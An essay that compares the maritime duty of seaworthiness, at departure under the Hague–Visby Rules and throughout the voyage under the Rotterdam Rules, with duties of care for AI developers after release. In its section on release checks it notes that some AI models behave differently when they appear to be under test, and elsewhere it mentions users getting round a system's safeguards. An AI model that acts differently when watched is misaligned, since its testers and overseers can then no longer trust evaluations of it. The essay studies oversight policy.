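# Seaworthiness at departure or throughout the voyage: should released AI systems carry a continuing duty of care?

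## What the two rules of sea law say and how they compare with AI

Seaworthiness is a ship's fitness for its voyage and cargo. Two international conventions differ on how long a shipping company must take reasonable care to ensure it. The Hague–Visby Rules, which date from 1924 and were amended in 1968, impose this duty before and at the start of the voyage. The Rotterdam Rules, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2008, extend it until the voyage ends.

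A similar choice arises with artificial intelligence (AI). The company that develops an AI system can test it before releasing it outside the company. In many cases, it can also monitor the system afterwards and repair or withdraw it when faults appear. A law that judges the developer only on the system's state at release resembles Hague–Visby, while one that requires reasonable care for as long as people use the system resembles Rotterdam. Sea law is useful for studying this choice because courts have spent a century working out what the first kind of duty means, down to loose nuts and missing notes on charts, and drafters at the United Nations wrote out the second kind in full.

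### Carriers and cargo owners

A merchant who wants to send goods overseas hands them to a carrier, the company that contracts to take them by sea. The carrier is often the shipowner, but it can also be a charterer, a company that hires someone else's ship and makes its own contracts with merchants. The Hague–Visby Rules, which the UK Parliament's *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971* (1971) gave the force of law, define "carrier" to include both. In return for the goods, the carrier issues a bill of lading, which records what it received and in what condition. The merchant can sell the bill while the ship is at sea, so the person who owns the cargo on arrival may never have dealt with the carrier.

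Cargo owners are badly placed to protect their goods. They are not on board, have usually never seen the ship, and learn of a leaking hatch only when the cargo comes out wet. The Hague–Visby Rules protect them by setting a minimum level of liability for the carrier and voiding any clause in the bill of lading that would reduce it. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), more than 95 states have ratified either the original Hague Rules or the amended Hague–Visby Rules, and traders often write the rules into contracts that would otherwise fall outside them. Both versions have the same provisions on seaworthiness, so a decision on one is a guide to the other.

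### What makes a ship seaworthy

English courts have extended seaworthiness well beyond a sound hull and working engines, and the UK Supreme Court reviewed their decisions in its 2021 judgment. A ship can be unseaworthy because of out-of-date charts, a crew without the necessary skill or knowledge, a poor system for maintaining the engines, or the residue of an old cargo in the holds. In a 1915 case, the court held that a ship carrying lemons from Naples to Marseille was unseaworthy when it left Naples because it had earlier called at Mombasa, then a plague port. The ship would therefore have to be fumigated at Marseille, which would damage the fruit.

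Judges usually apply the prudent owner test to decide whether a defect makes a ship unseaworthy. The test comes from a passage first published in 1900 in a treatise on carriage by sea, and an English court adopted it in 1905. The judge imagines a careful owner who knows about the defect and asks whether that owner would have had it repaired before sending the ship to sea. If so, the ship was unseaworthy. The real owner's ignorance doesn't matter at this stage, because the test assumes knowledge of the defect. The ship must be as fit as an ordinary careful owner would want for the likely conditions of that voyage, but it need not be perfect.

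The 2021 case concerned the container ship *CMA CGM Libra*, which left the Chinese port of Xiamen for Hong Kong on 18 May 2011. The ship carried an official notice warning that many depths in the approaches to the port were shallower than the charts showed. The crew did not copy the warning onto the working chart or into the passage plan, the written route plan that a ship prepares before it sails. The master then decided to leave the marked channel, and the ship struck a shoal. Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The owners asked the cargo owners to share losses totalling about $13 million, as maritime law allows when everyone's property has been in danger together. About 8% of the cargo owners refused to pay because they said the owners were at fault. Applying the test, the trial judge found it "inconceivable" that a prudent owner would have let the ship leave with such a plan. The judge therefore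 held that the missing warning made the ship unseaworthy, and the UK Supreme Court agreed.

The prudent-owner test has limits. In a 1982 case, the master of the *Aquacharm* had loaded too much cargo for the ship to pass through the Panama Canal. Any prudent owner would have corrected the mistake before departure, but the Court of Appeal held that the ship was seaworthy because the overloading caused only delay and expense, not danger. In borderline cases, a judge may therefore first have to ask whether the defect affects safe carriage. The test is also difficult to apply to defects that the crew can easily fix. These make a ship unseaworthy only if the crew could not reasonably be expected to deal with them before any danger arises, as when cargo blocks the way to an open porthole that a sailor could otherwise shut when the weather turns.

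What a prudent owner would insist on also depends on the knowledge and practice of the time, so better equipment or methods can raise the standard. For example, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, issued guidelines on passage planning in 1999, and by 2011 the practice was so well established that the judge could treat a bad plan as a serious defect.

### Due diligence as a standard of care

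Finding a ship unseaworthy does not settle who pays, though it very nearly did at common law, the judge-made law that governed English carriers before the conventions. Unless the contract provided otherwise, a carrier gave an absolute promise that the ship was seaworthy. Lord Blackburn explained in 1877 that this meant not just doing one's best but "that the ship should really be fit". A carrier was liable even for a flaw that nobody could have found, despite having taken every possible precaution.

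The Hague Rules replaced this promise in 1924 with a duty to exercise due diligence, which means reasonable care. Under section 3 of the UK's 1971 Act, courts may no longer read an absolute promise of seaworthiness into a contract to which the rules apply. After applying the prudent owner test, a court must now also ask whether a lack of care caused the unseaworthiness. The carrier has to prove that it took reasonable care, and it is not liable if the defect was latent, meaning that reasonable checking would not have found it.

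The qualifier "due diligence" predates the Rotterdam Rules. It was in the Hague Rules of 1924 and, before that, in a model bill of lading of 1882. The Rotterdam Rules changed how long the carrier must exercise due diligence. Describing the Hague duty as strict and the Rotterdam duty as softer confuses the Hague Rules with the common law they displaced.

Reasonable care is nonetheless more demanding in sea law than it sounds. The owners of the *CMA CGM Libra* lost their case because the master and second officer had prepared the plan carelessly, and their carelessness counted as the carrier's. The owners had argued that they hired a competent master, supplied the right charts and notices, and set up a proper safety system with regular audits. The trial judge accepted that the master was competent, and the cargo owners' own expert did not criticise the safety system. The UK Supreme Court relied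 on a 1961 House of Lords decision about the *Muncaster Castle*. In that case, the carrier's agents had sent the ship to a reputable repair firm, whose fitter failed to tighten the nuts on some inspection covers. The fault was not visible. Rough weather loosened the covers, water came in and damaged the cargo, and the carrier was liable.

Due diligence in this sense requires care in each piece of work that goes into making the ship fit, whoever does the work. A good procedure is not enough if somebody fails to follow it. But the carrier is not to blame if a shipbuilder did bad work and concealed it before the carrier had anything to do with the ship, and a careful inspection on taking it over would not have revealed the fault. This limit will matter for AI, where a company may build its product on a model that another company trained.

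### The two texts side by side

Berlingieri's November 2009 conference paper, *A Comparative Analysis of the Hague-Visby Rules, the Hamburg Rules*, prints the conventions in parallel columns, and their operative wording is brief.

| Point | Hague–Visby Rules | Rotterdam Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "before and at the beginning of the voyage" (Article III, rule 1) | "before, at the beginning of, and during the voyage by sea" (Article 14) |
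| Standard | "due diligence" | "due diligence" |
| Ship | "make the ship seaworthy" | "make and keep the ship seaworthy" |
| Crew and supplies | "properly man, equip and supply the ship" | the same in modern wording, and keep it so "throughout the voyage" |
| Holds | make them "fit and safe" for the goods | make and keep them so, along with any containers that the carrier supplies |
| Care of the cargo | "properly and carefully load, handle, stow, carry, keep, care for, and discharge" (Article III, rule 2) | nearly the same list, from receipt of the goods to delivery (Article 13) |

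For the Hague duty, the beginning of the voyage is a period of time. In 1959 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Canada, held that the duty runs at least from the start of loading until the ship sets out. The crew in that case had used an acetylene torch to thaw frozen pipes in port and started a fire that led to the loss of the ship, and the carrier was liable. The UK Supreme Court observed that the carrier would probably have escaped liability if the crew had done the same thing at sea, because the Hague–Visby Rules excuse a carrier both for its crew's negligence in navigating or managing the ship and for most fires.

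The older rules also regulate the voyage itself, contrary to a second common misreading. Their duty to care for the cargo applies from loading to discharge (see the last row of the table), so a carrier that lets a refrigerated hold warm up in mid-ocean is liable for the spoiled meat unless one of the listed exceptions protects it. Berlingieri notes in passing that the duty to look after the goods was already continuous before the Rotterdam Rules made the seaworthiness duty continuous too.

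The departure duty requires a ship to leave port fit for the whole intended voyage, which includes having proper systems for what the crew will do on the way. In the 2021 case, the UK Supreme Court considered mistakes that officers might make at sea in carrying out or monitoring a passage plan. The carrier could normally rely on the exception for negligent navigation, but not if the mistakes came from its own failure to set up proper systems for that work, because the ship would then have been unseaworthy when it left.

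Article 14 therefore fills a narrower gap than the headline difference suggests. It concerns a ship that sails with sound systems and a competent crew but becomes unfit on the way. Suppose a pump fails on the fifth day and there are spare parts in the store. Under Hague–Visby, the carrier has no duty at that point to restore the ship's seaworthiness as such, although it must still look after the cargo. Under Rotterdam, it must take reasonable care to repair the pump. Berlingieri accepts that a carrier cannot do everything at sea that it could do in port, and asks only for what is possible there. The same standard applies throughout the voyage, though the actions it requires depend on the means available.

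### Five ratifications out of twenty

The Rotterdam Rules are not in force. They will take effect twelve months after the twentieth state ratifies them or takes an equivalent step, as the ship insurer Steamship Mutual told its members in 2009. The treaty record on the website of UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, lists five parties: Spain (2011), Togo (2012), Congo (2014), Cameroon (2017) and Benin (2019). Another 21 states have signed without ratifying, among them the United States, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Greece. UNCITRAL (2026) showed the same five parties in an overview dated 21 August 2026, and the next edition, dated 1 September, still marked the convention as not yet in force.

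No state has joined the Rotterdam Rules since November 2019. Article 14 is good evidence of how lawyers would draft a continuing duty, but no court has yet had to apply it as part of a treaty in force, so it doesn't show how well such a duty works. The low number of ratifications is only weak evidence against the duty itself, because the Rules also cover inland transport, electronic documents and much else, and a government may dislike any part of them.

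The Hamburg Rules of 1978, a rival convention that is in force, give the carrier a continuing responsibility for cargo. They contain no separate duty of seaworthiness. Instead, Berlingieri explains, the carrier is liable for damage that occurs while it has charge of the goods unless it proves that it and its staff took all reasonable measures to prevent the damage. This rule applies whether the ship was unfit at departure or became unfit during the voyage.

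### How the terms correspond

Published scholarship does not appear to have compared seaworthiness with the duties of AI developers at any length, so the pairs in the next table are an analogy to test. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work or product, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. Developers release models as either hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can observe, change or withdraw it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

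| At sea | In AI | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Release | Fair. Both are natural points for a check, but control after them differs. |
| Survey of the ship | Testing before release | Fair. Both look for faults in advance, and both miss some. |
| Voyage | Period of use | Weak. A voyage has a route and an end. |
| Carrier | Developer | Good for hosted models, weak for open-weight ones. |
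| Crew | Deployer | Weak. The crew work for the carrier, and the deployer works for itself. |
| Cargo owner | User | Weak. Many people whom AI may harm are not users and have no contract. |

Control is the main difficulty in the first and fourth rows. After a ship sails, the carrier can still send orders to the master, arrange a repair at the next port or tell the ship to turn back, though this is harder than acting before departure. The developer of a hosted model has more control after release because it can change the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model has much less. It can publish a warning or a corrected version, but people who have the old copy may keep using it. Ships at sea fall between these cases, and an argument from seaworthiness that works for one kind of release may fail for the other.

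The third row has a more basic weakness than the lack of an end date. Seaworthiness means fitness to carry a particular cargo on a particular route in a particular season, and the prudent owner test depends on those details. A ship that is fit to carry coal along a coast in June may be unfit to take grain across the Atlantic in January. Some AI systems have a similarly definite job, such as reading chest X-rays in one hospital. But people use a general-purpose model for homework, software and medical questions on the same day, so a careful developer who asks whether it is fit must first decide for which of these uses.

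In sea law, the shipper is a closer match for deployers than the crew is. In the *Kapitan Sakharov*, one of the cases the UK Supreme Court reviewed, a shipper had packed dangerous cargo in a container without declaring it. The cargo made the ship unseaworthy, but the carrier had not failed in due diligence, because packing the container was the shipper's job and nothing had alerted the carrier to the danger. A deployer that connects a model to a use its developer neither knew of nor could reasonably have discovered is in much the same position as that shipper. The crew comparison fits best where the developer's own staff run the system for a customer.

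The last pair is the least reliable. A cargo owner has a contract with the carrier and stands to lose goods whose value is easy to establish. Article IV of the Hague–Visby Rules caps the compensation by package or by weight, unless the shipper declared a higher value. An AI system can harm people who never agreed to anything with its developer, as when a lender relying on a faulty model refuses someone a loan, or a criminal uses a model to defraud a stranger. Any duty to these people therefore needs a different basis from the contract between a carrier and its customer.

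Even so, the conventions help separate three possible rules for AI. The first applies Hague–Visby as if the system made a single voyage, with one check at release. The developer must take reasonable care that the system is safe when it first reaches the public, and later events matter only as evidence of its condition on that day.

The second option is a new check at each update. Developers often alter a system after release by retraining the model, adding tools or changing its safeguards, and this rule would require the same care for each change as for the first release. Hague–Visby also has a counterpart to this rule, since the carrier's duty applies anew to each voyage. However, the update rule would not cover a system that stays the same while its surroundings change, for example when users discover a way round its safeguards six months after the last update.

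The third option, a continuing duty, covers that case. The developer would have to take reasonable care to keep the system safe for as long as it is in use, whether or not anyone alters it. As in Article 14, this duty would apply in addition to the check at release. Since it would require only reasonable care, a developer who did what was reasonably possible would not be liable merely because the system later proved unsafe.

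## Why the duty stopped at departure and why it was extended

Australia's 1904 statute tied the duty of seaworthiness to the start of the voyage, while Canada's 1910 statute also obliged the carrier to keep the ship seaworthy. The drafters of the Hague Rules followed Australia in 1921, and a United Nations working group reversed that choice in 2003. Some of the arguments for the change apply only to ships, but others apply to any product its maker can still access after release.

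### From the Harter Act to the Hague draft

Nineteenth-century shipowners had enough bargaining power to write clauses into their bills of lading that freed them from liability even for negligence. Sooksripaisarnkit's *Enhancing of Carriers’ Liabilities in the Rotterdam Rules* points out that English courts upheld these clauses. The US Congress restricted such clauses in the Harter Act of 1893, which made it unlawful for a bill of lading to weaken the carrier's obligation to use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy. In exchange, a carrier that had used due diligence was not liable for errors in navigating or managing the ship.

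The Harter Act set no period for the duty. Berlingieri traces the period through the next three texts in *The discipline in the rotterdam rules of the obligations of the carrier*. The Australian Act referred to an obligation to make the ship seaworthy at the beginning of the voyage. The Canadian Act required the carrier to "make and keep the ship seaworthy". The draft put to the Hague conference in 1921 took the Australian approach, with the phrase "before and at the beginning of the voyage", which still applies.

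Merchants and shipowners had different reasons for wanting an agreement. At the conference, a delegate named McConechy complained that the big liner companies settled their terms among themselves, so a merchant had to accept those terms or see the cargo shut out. His speech is in *The Travaux Préparatoires*, a collection of drafting records from the Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers that helped prepare both the Hague and the Rotterdam Rules. The shipping companies probably wanted to avoid legislation that several countries were threatening, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Bill of Lading System* (1921). A. P. Möller, a Danish owner of tramp ships, which have no fixed routes, told the next year's conference that British owners had urged the Rules on their foreign colleagues to forestall a British statute. He compared himself to a man "receiving medicine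 when there is nothing wrong with him".

Shippers and shipowners were each told that the Hague terms favoured them. The newspaper reported a Mr Ashbolt's opinion that the terms were better for shippers than the Australian Act. In 1923 the chairman of the drafting commission told reluctant Scandinavian owners that existing national statutes, including Canada's, were harsher on shipowners than the proposed convention. Neither man mentioned how long the duty of seaworthiness should last, so it is only a guess that limiting the duty to departure was one of the concessions that won the owners' agreement.

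### The reason given in 1921

The drafters explained that they ended the duty at departure because a duty to keep the ship seaworthy would conflict with the principle that a carrier is not responsible for an accident of navigation. Suppose a ship strikes an uncharted rock and water enters the hull. The ship is now unseaworthy, so a carrier bound to keep it seaworthy would seem to be in breach from the moment of impact, even though another rule excuses the carrier for the accident. According to Berlingieri, the conference accepted this explanation without discussion.

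Berlingieri calls this argument misconceived because the conflict would exist only if the duty were strict, and the Hague Rules required only due diligence. A carrier whose ship hits a rock despite careful navigation is not in breach, even if the crew cannot repair the hull on board, but it must then call at the nearest port for repairs. Similarly, the carrier is not liable for the death or illness of a sailor whom the ship needs for safety, but it must replace that sailor as soon as it reasonably can. In a sense, Berlingieri was correcting his own family's work. Sturley (2024), in *Berlingieri Lecture 2024*, recalls discovering that a Francesco Berlingieri had been prominent in negotiating the Hague Rules, and learning by letter that he was the later Berlingieri's grandfather.

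The reply deals with accidents that nobody could have prevented, but it is less complete for accidents that the crew cause. Under the *Muncaster Castle* decision, a carrier is liable for the carelessness of anyone who does the work of making its ship fit. If that duty continued at sea, an engineer who neglected a pump in mid-ocean would put the carrier in breach. Yet the Hague Rules excuse the carrier for its crew's negligence in managing the ship, which would include neglecting a pump. Sooksripaisarnkit explains that a carrier can rely on the listed exceptions only if it has fulfilled its duty of seaworthiness. A continuing duty would therefore have removed much of the protection that the exception gave, so the conflict that the delegates of 1921 noticed was real, although they described it too broadly.

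The Rotterdam Rules resolve the conflict between the longer duty and the exception for negligent navigation and management by removing the exception. Article 17 keeps most of the old list of excuses but omits that one.

A continuing duty for AI could raise the same problem. A statute might excuse a developer for harm that deployers cause by misusing its model, and also require the developer to keep the model reasonably safe in use. If a deployer's misuse exposes a weakness that the developer could repair, the excuse and the duty lead to opposite results. The statute's drafters would have to specify which prevails, as the Hague drafters did for ships by ending the duty at departure.

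### The United Nations debate

The 1968 amendments did not change the seaworthiness duty. The Hamburg Rules of 1978 came largely from newly independent states, which thought the Hague system favoured countries with large fleets, but the main maritime nations did not join. By the 1990s there were several competing conventions.

The project that became the Rotterdam Rules began in 1996, when UNCITRAL considered a proposal to fill gaps in the law on transport documents and to provide for electronic ones. Some participants warned that reopening liability would discourage states from joining the Hamburg Rules, and others replied that liability was not the main object. That position softened during the consultations, and when the commission set up a working group in 2001, it decided that the draft should cover liability too.

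The secretariat circulated that draft in January 2002, with a commentary, as UNCITRAL's *Preliminary draft instrument on the carriage of goods by sea* (2002). The seaworthiness article had the words "and during" and "and keep" in square brackets, the usual sign that negotiators have not agreed on a phrase. The duty would become continuous if the words stayed, and would otherwise remain as it was in 1924.

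The commentary's main argument for keeping them is that a private duty that stopped at departure seemed inconsistent with the ISM Code, the public safety rules that already required shipping companies to run a continuing safety system. In *Being Seaworthy in Singapore*, a critique of Article 14, Tan answers that the two need not match. If the aim is compliance with public safety rules, inspectors can secure it, and Singapore's port authority can detain a ship that breaks them. That is a fair answer on compliance, but detaining a ship does not compensate a merchant whose cargo has already been damaged.

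On the other side, some participants thought that the duty to care for the cargo might already oblige a carrier to make the ship seaworthy again during the voyage. Others said that a continuing duty could place "harsh and sometimes impracticable duties" on a carrier at sea and significantly broaden its responsibilities. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a duty that mostly repeats an existing one cannot add much to it. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether the carrier can still rely on the exception for negligent management. If it can, the exception can defeat a claim based on care of the cargo when the damage came from neglect of the ship, so the new duty would add substantially to the carrier's responsibilities. If the exception is removed, the two duties largely overlap, as the UNCITRAL commentary notes.

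The last objection was that courts would need years of new case law to settle what the longer duty meant. The drafters took this kind of concern seriously. Some participants thought a general rule of fault would be enough, but the drafters kept a separate duty of seaworthiness partly to preserve the existing decisions. The decisions on what makes a ship unseaworthy would still be useful under Article 14, though, and the new questions would be about what a careful carrier does about a defect when the ship is far from a repair yard.

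The working group removed the brackets and made the duty continuous in Vienna in October 2003. CMI (2003) reported the result in two accounts, one by Berlingieri, who took part in the decision as head of the Italian delegation and later defended it. According to the same newsletter, the session produced "not many firm conclusions". The delegates postponed the general basis of the carrier's liability for a year and left open how to treat individually negotiated contracts, which suggests that they found seaworthiness one of the easier questions.

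The final text goes slightly further than the bracketed 2002 draft, which applied the word "keep" to the ship and its holds but not to the crew and supplies. Article 14 covers those as well. The General Assembly adopted the convention on 11 December 2008.

### Owners in constant touch with their ships

Supporters of the longer duty also point to better communications. They say an owner in the 1920s lost control of the ship when it left port and could not fairly be held responsible for its condition afterwards. Berlingieri writes that today's owner can normally stay in constant contact with the ship and so exercise due diligence at any time. Sooksripaisarnkit adds that satellite links connect the crew with staff on shore, and that agents around the world can arrange a temporary or permanent repair at the nearest port. Even Tan, who opposes Article 14, accepts that the old assumption about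 lost control no longer holds.

The argument is historically weak. The drafters' stated reason in 1921 concerned accidents of navigation, not communications. Canada had imposed a continuing duty eleven years earlier, when owners had even less contact with their ships. A carrier's liability for its crew has also never depended on being able to communicate with them. The Hague Rules themselves made the carrier responsible for the cargo until discharge, although the master looking after it was just as hard to reach.

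Communications change what the company itself can reasonably do during a voyage. Staff on shore can now diagnose a fault, order a part or divert the ship, and a court could ask why they did not. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give this. Ülgener would hold the carrier liable during the voyage only for decisions that it made or should have made then, and stresses that the master has control at sea. Sooksripaisarnkit objects that Ülgener underrates instant communication and that Article 14 sets a single standard for the whole period. Berlingieri reads the article as setting a constant standard while the means available to meet it vary, which narrows the disagreement.

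Contact also depends on what the people on board choose to report, even when the ship has a satellite telephone. In the *Tasman Pioneer* case, which the Supreme Court of New Zealand decided in 2010, the master took a short cut to keep to his schedule and struck rocks. He sailed on without telling the owner or the authorities, had the chart altered and asked his colleagues to lie about the cause. The delay in getting help let seawater damage the cargo. The court held that the owner could still rely on the exception for negligent navigation.

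The argument from communications is stronger for a hosted model than for a ship, because the developer doesn't have to act through a master. It can observe the system's behaviour without waiting for a report, and restore an earlier version or switch off a feature without first reaching a port. One repair reaches every user. The 2002 commentary's complaint about impracticable duties at sea is much weaker here, because the developer of a hosted model is never limited to the tools on board.

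Two things weaken the comparison. A carrier that learns of water in the hold knows it has a problem, but a developer with access to its system may have a record of a conversation without knowing that the user acted on bad advice in it. The reach of a repair can also be a drawback. Diverting one ship delays its cargo, but changing a hosted model alters it for every business that has built on it, including those the fault never affected. Reasonable care would have to take account of those businesses.

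The same reasoning weakens the case for a continuing duty on developers of open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer has less control than the owner of 1921, who still employed the master. If control is the only basis for a continuing duty, the developer owes little after release beyond warnings and corrected versions, and a company could reduce its duty by giving up control. Sea law avoided that result by making carriers answer for their crews whether or not they could reach them. An AI law that relied on control alone would need some other protection at release, when the developer can still choose whether to give up control.

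### What the longer duty might cost

Tan sets out the commercial case against Article 14. Carriers unsure what due diligence requires in mid-ocean would take precautions that cost more than they are worth. Insurers facing the same uncertainty would raise premiums, and carriers would pass both costs on to shippers through higher freight rates. Cargo owners would then pay for a protection meant to benefit them, and some would ship less. Tan bases part of this argument on a speech by the president of the Union of Greek Shipowners, whose members had an obvious interest in the outcome, and concedes that nobody has proved the effect empirically.

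In 2014, Sooksripaisarnkit expected Article 14 to cost owners almost nothing, because the ISM Code already required them to inspect and repair their ships throughout the voyage. He expected the main expense to come from losing the exception for negligent navigation, since even a competent officer can cause a collision, and the owner would then face claims for a whole shipload of cargo. But he added that liability was capped and that owners, whose bargaining position was weak after the 2008 downturn, would find it hard to raise freight rates.

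Both estimates are uncertain. A company that already maintains its ships for the regulator may still spend more once cargo owners can sue over that maintenance, because it must keep evidence and defend claims. The point about bargaining power applies to a slack market, and freight markets recover. However, much of the supposed increase in cost is a transfer from cargo owners and their insurers to carriers. When the carrier is not liable for ruined cargo, the merchant or the merchant's insurer bears the loss, so higher premiums for carriers should come with lower premiums for cargo. The net cost to trade is what the parties spend on extra precautions and disputes, minus the value of the damage that better care prevents. No one can measure this net cost until courts apply the rule.

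The worry about certainty is better founded. Tan argues that Article 14 leaves it unclear when the voyage ends, makes it hard for a carrier to prove its diligence after a ship has sunk, and can force a carrier to choose between repairing the ship and delivering on time. Insurers would have to price each of these problems before a court had ruled on it.

Existing contracts offer a little evidence on whether owners can accept a continuing duty. Standard forms for time charters, in which the customer hires the ship for a period, commonly require the owner to keep it seaworthy throughout. Voyage charters, which cover a single voyage, often omit this requirement. Tan's explanation is that the owner under a time charter earns hire for the whole period, while the owner under a voyage charter pays nearly all the running costs. Tan fears that Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules would impose the heavier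 duty on voyage charters too, but this fear is mostly misplaced. The Rules do not govern a charter between the owner and the charterer, though they can protect someone else who later acquires the bill of lading.

The difference between the two charters has a parallel in AI. A developer that sells access to a hosted model by subscription or by use earns income for as long as the model is in service, much like the owner under a time charter, and can spend part of that income on upkeep. A developer that gives away an open-weight model earns no such income from the copies. Cost, like control, therefore makes a continuing duty easier to justify for hosted models.

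### What the low number of ratifications shows

Sooksripaisarnkit remarked that none of the states that had ratified the Rotterdam Rules by June 2014 owned a large commercial fleet. Tan notes that none of the top five centres in a 2017 index of shipping cities had signed up, and suggests that governments are waiting for the major trading nations to act first. Carriers prefer to litigate where the law suits them, so a state that adopts a stricter rule alone may lose legal business to its neighbours.

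This record shows that the leading shipping states have not found the convention as a whole attractive enough to adopt before others do. It is much weaker evidence of what they think of Article 14, because they may have objected to other parts of the convention. The 2002 draft already had seventeen chapters, and the convention also removes the exception for negligent navigation. Sooksripaisarnkit supports both the longer duty and the end of the exception, but leaves open whether states should adopt the full convention.

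The departure rule's long life is weak evidence in its favour for a similar reason. According to the record in CMI, the chairman of the drafting commission recommended the convention to shipowners in 1923 because no one could alter it without general agreement. He was offering them protection against stricter national laws. The treaty is hard to change, which has helped keep the 1921 wording in force long after shipping changed.

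## What a safety check at release can establish

The rule that ends a carrier's duty at departure has merits apart from how hard the treaty is to change. A court has to examine only one ship on one day, and its findings can decide who pays for an accident later in the voyage. A release standard for AI, meaning a safety requirement that applies as of the moment of release, would share those merits. Unlike ships, however, some AI models behave differently when they appear to be under test, which would make the standard harder to apply.

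### The case for a single check

Sir Norman Hill, who represented British shipowners at the drafting conference of 1921, wanted the owner's duty to have a clear end. In his view, the ship should be seaworthy when loading starts and again when it sails. Hill said of the owner, "If he has done that, he has done his duty", in a speech the UK Supreme Court quoted a century later.

If the duty applies at a fixed date, the developer knows what it must have ready by then, and later disputes are simpler. A court can look at one version of the model, the test results available that day and the precautions careful developers were taking at the time. If the duty runs for years, the parties must first settle which month is in dispute, and the model and its known faults may differ from month to month. Hindsight also becomes a bigger danger, because a fault that looks obvious after an accident may have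 been one of many unexplained oddities in the records the week before.

Release is also when outsiders have the most leverage over the developer. Nobody depends on the system yet, so the developer can retrain, delay or drop it without cutting off a customer. A regulator that withholds permission delays future income, while one that acts a year later has to take a working product away from its users. Correcting a model is also technically harder after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that developers must correct a model in service on the fly and to short deadlines, which rules out retraining the whole model. They use this to explain why auditing after release is hard, but it is also a reason to find as many faults as possible beforehand.

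The argument is strongest where nobody can undo a release, as with an open-weight model. Even a hosted model can do damage that outlasts its withdrawal. If it explains to a criminal how to break into a hospital's network, the criminal still has the explanation after the model is switched off, so a duty to repair comes too late for that kind of harm.

All this supports a check at release, but a law could require one and still require care afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls evaluation before release necessary but proposes moving the "center of gravity for control" to gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

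### The missing warning on the *CMA CGM Libra*

The case of the container ship that ran aground off Xiamen in 2011 shows how much a court can include in a duty that ends at departure. The official notice on board contained a warning of shallow water and gave the least depth in the marked channel as 14 metres at low tide, which was enough for the ship at all times. The trial judge found that an ordinarily careful sailor who read both statements would conclude that the ship was safe inside the channel and unsafe outside it. The passage plan kept the ship in the channel, but the crew had failed to copy the warning onto the plan or the working chart, so the officers could not see from either why they had to stay there.

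On the way out, the master decided to pass west of buoy 14.1, which took the ship out of the channel. The ship then hit a shoal that the chart did not mark, though the chart did show a depth of 1.2 metres that might have been part of it. The judge held that the master's decision was negligent. These facts seem at first to favour the owners, because the ship grounded after departure, a competent master had made a bad decision, and the Hague Rules excuse a carrier for negligent navigation.

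The judge then asked why the master had made that decision. One of the expert witnesses described a proper passage plan as a way of preventing bad decisions during a passage. The judge found that a note on the chart would have reminded the master of the danger and would most probably have kept the master in the channel. The crew's failure to add the note before the ship sailed was therefore a real cause of the grounding.

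On appeal, the owners argued that seaworthiness concerns the ship and its equipment, whereas planning a route is navigation and so falls under the exception. The UK Supreme Court accepted that planning is navigation and that the crew's omission could count as a navigational fault. But it held that the exception does not protect a carrier when carelessness before departure has made the ship unseaworthy. The court added that a ship that sailed with no passage plan would also be unseaworthy, even if the crew had everything they needed on board to write one.

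By the same reasoning, a developer could fail a release standard because it had no plan for what would happen after release. No court has applied this reasoning to AI, so the claim rests on the analogy alone. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The test results are good, but nobody is assigned to read complaints, and the engineers have never tried to restore an earlier version. Three weeks later the chatbot starts to recommend dangerous doses, and it stays online for another fortnight. The gap in the company's preparations already existed at release, although the harm came later. A careful developer who had known about the gap would have closed it before releasing the chatbot.

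Developers can plan before release how they will monitor a system afterwards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, has a section on monitoring after launch as well as sections on testing. A judge would still have to decide whether a particular plan was good enough.

A developer that releases a system without a monitoring plan may not be able to excuse the omission by saying it could write one later. Shipowners have sometimes succeeded with a similar argument. In a 1924 case, a ship lacked an emergency guy, a rope that steadies lifting gear. The court held that this did not make the ship unseaworthy, because the materials were on board and the crew could have rigged one in about a quarter of an hour. The owners of the *CMA CGM Libra* could not make that argument about a properly marked chart, because officers were unlikely to reopen the planning stage once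 the ship was moving, and the danger lay in the first part of the voyage. A monitoring plan is more like the chart than the rope, because a fault may do harm on the first day, and a developer that is not monitoring may never learn that it needs a plan.

This reasoning has limits. When the owners warned that the decision would bring more claims against them, the UK Supreme Court replied that a claimant must prove both that the defect was serious enough to make the ship unseaworthy and that it caused the loss. Careless steering on the day will cause many groundings, whatever the plan contained. The *CMA CGM Libra* was unusual because the crew could not have detected the shoal by keeping a careful lookout. Someone harmed by an AI system would likewise have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm. If the chatbot gave its dangerous advice in the first hour, before any reasonable monitoring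 could have caught it, the lack of a plan made no difference.

A release standard would not hold a developer liable for having a good plan and then ignoring it. If an alarm sounds three weeks after release and the engineer on duty dismisses it, the developer has still met the standard, because it applies only on release day. At sea, the carrier would normally escape liability for an equivalent mistake by its officers. A continuing duty would make the developer liable for the engineer's carelessness.

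### Four kinds of later failure

Whether a release check can catch a failure depends on how the failure arises. The system may have had a hidden fault from the start, or an update may have added one. The system may also stay the same while its users, its tools or the attacks on it change. Or people may learn more about the risks and no longer consider the system good enough.

Release checks are meant to find hidden faults, such as the loose nuts on the *Muncaster Castle* or a medical model's misreading of one rare abbreviation. Whether testers find such a fault depends partly on luck. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They note that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a fault may not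 appear on the day of the test. They call testing before release valuable, but observe that testers mostly work in controlled conditions that cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

A safety check at the original release cannot find a fault that a later update adds. Finding it would require a new check at the time of the update.

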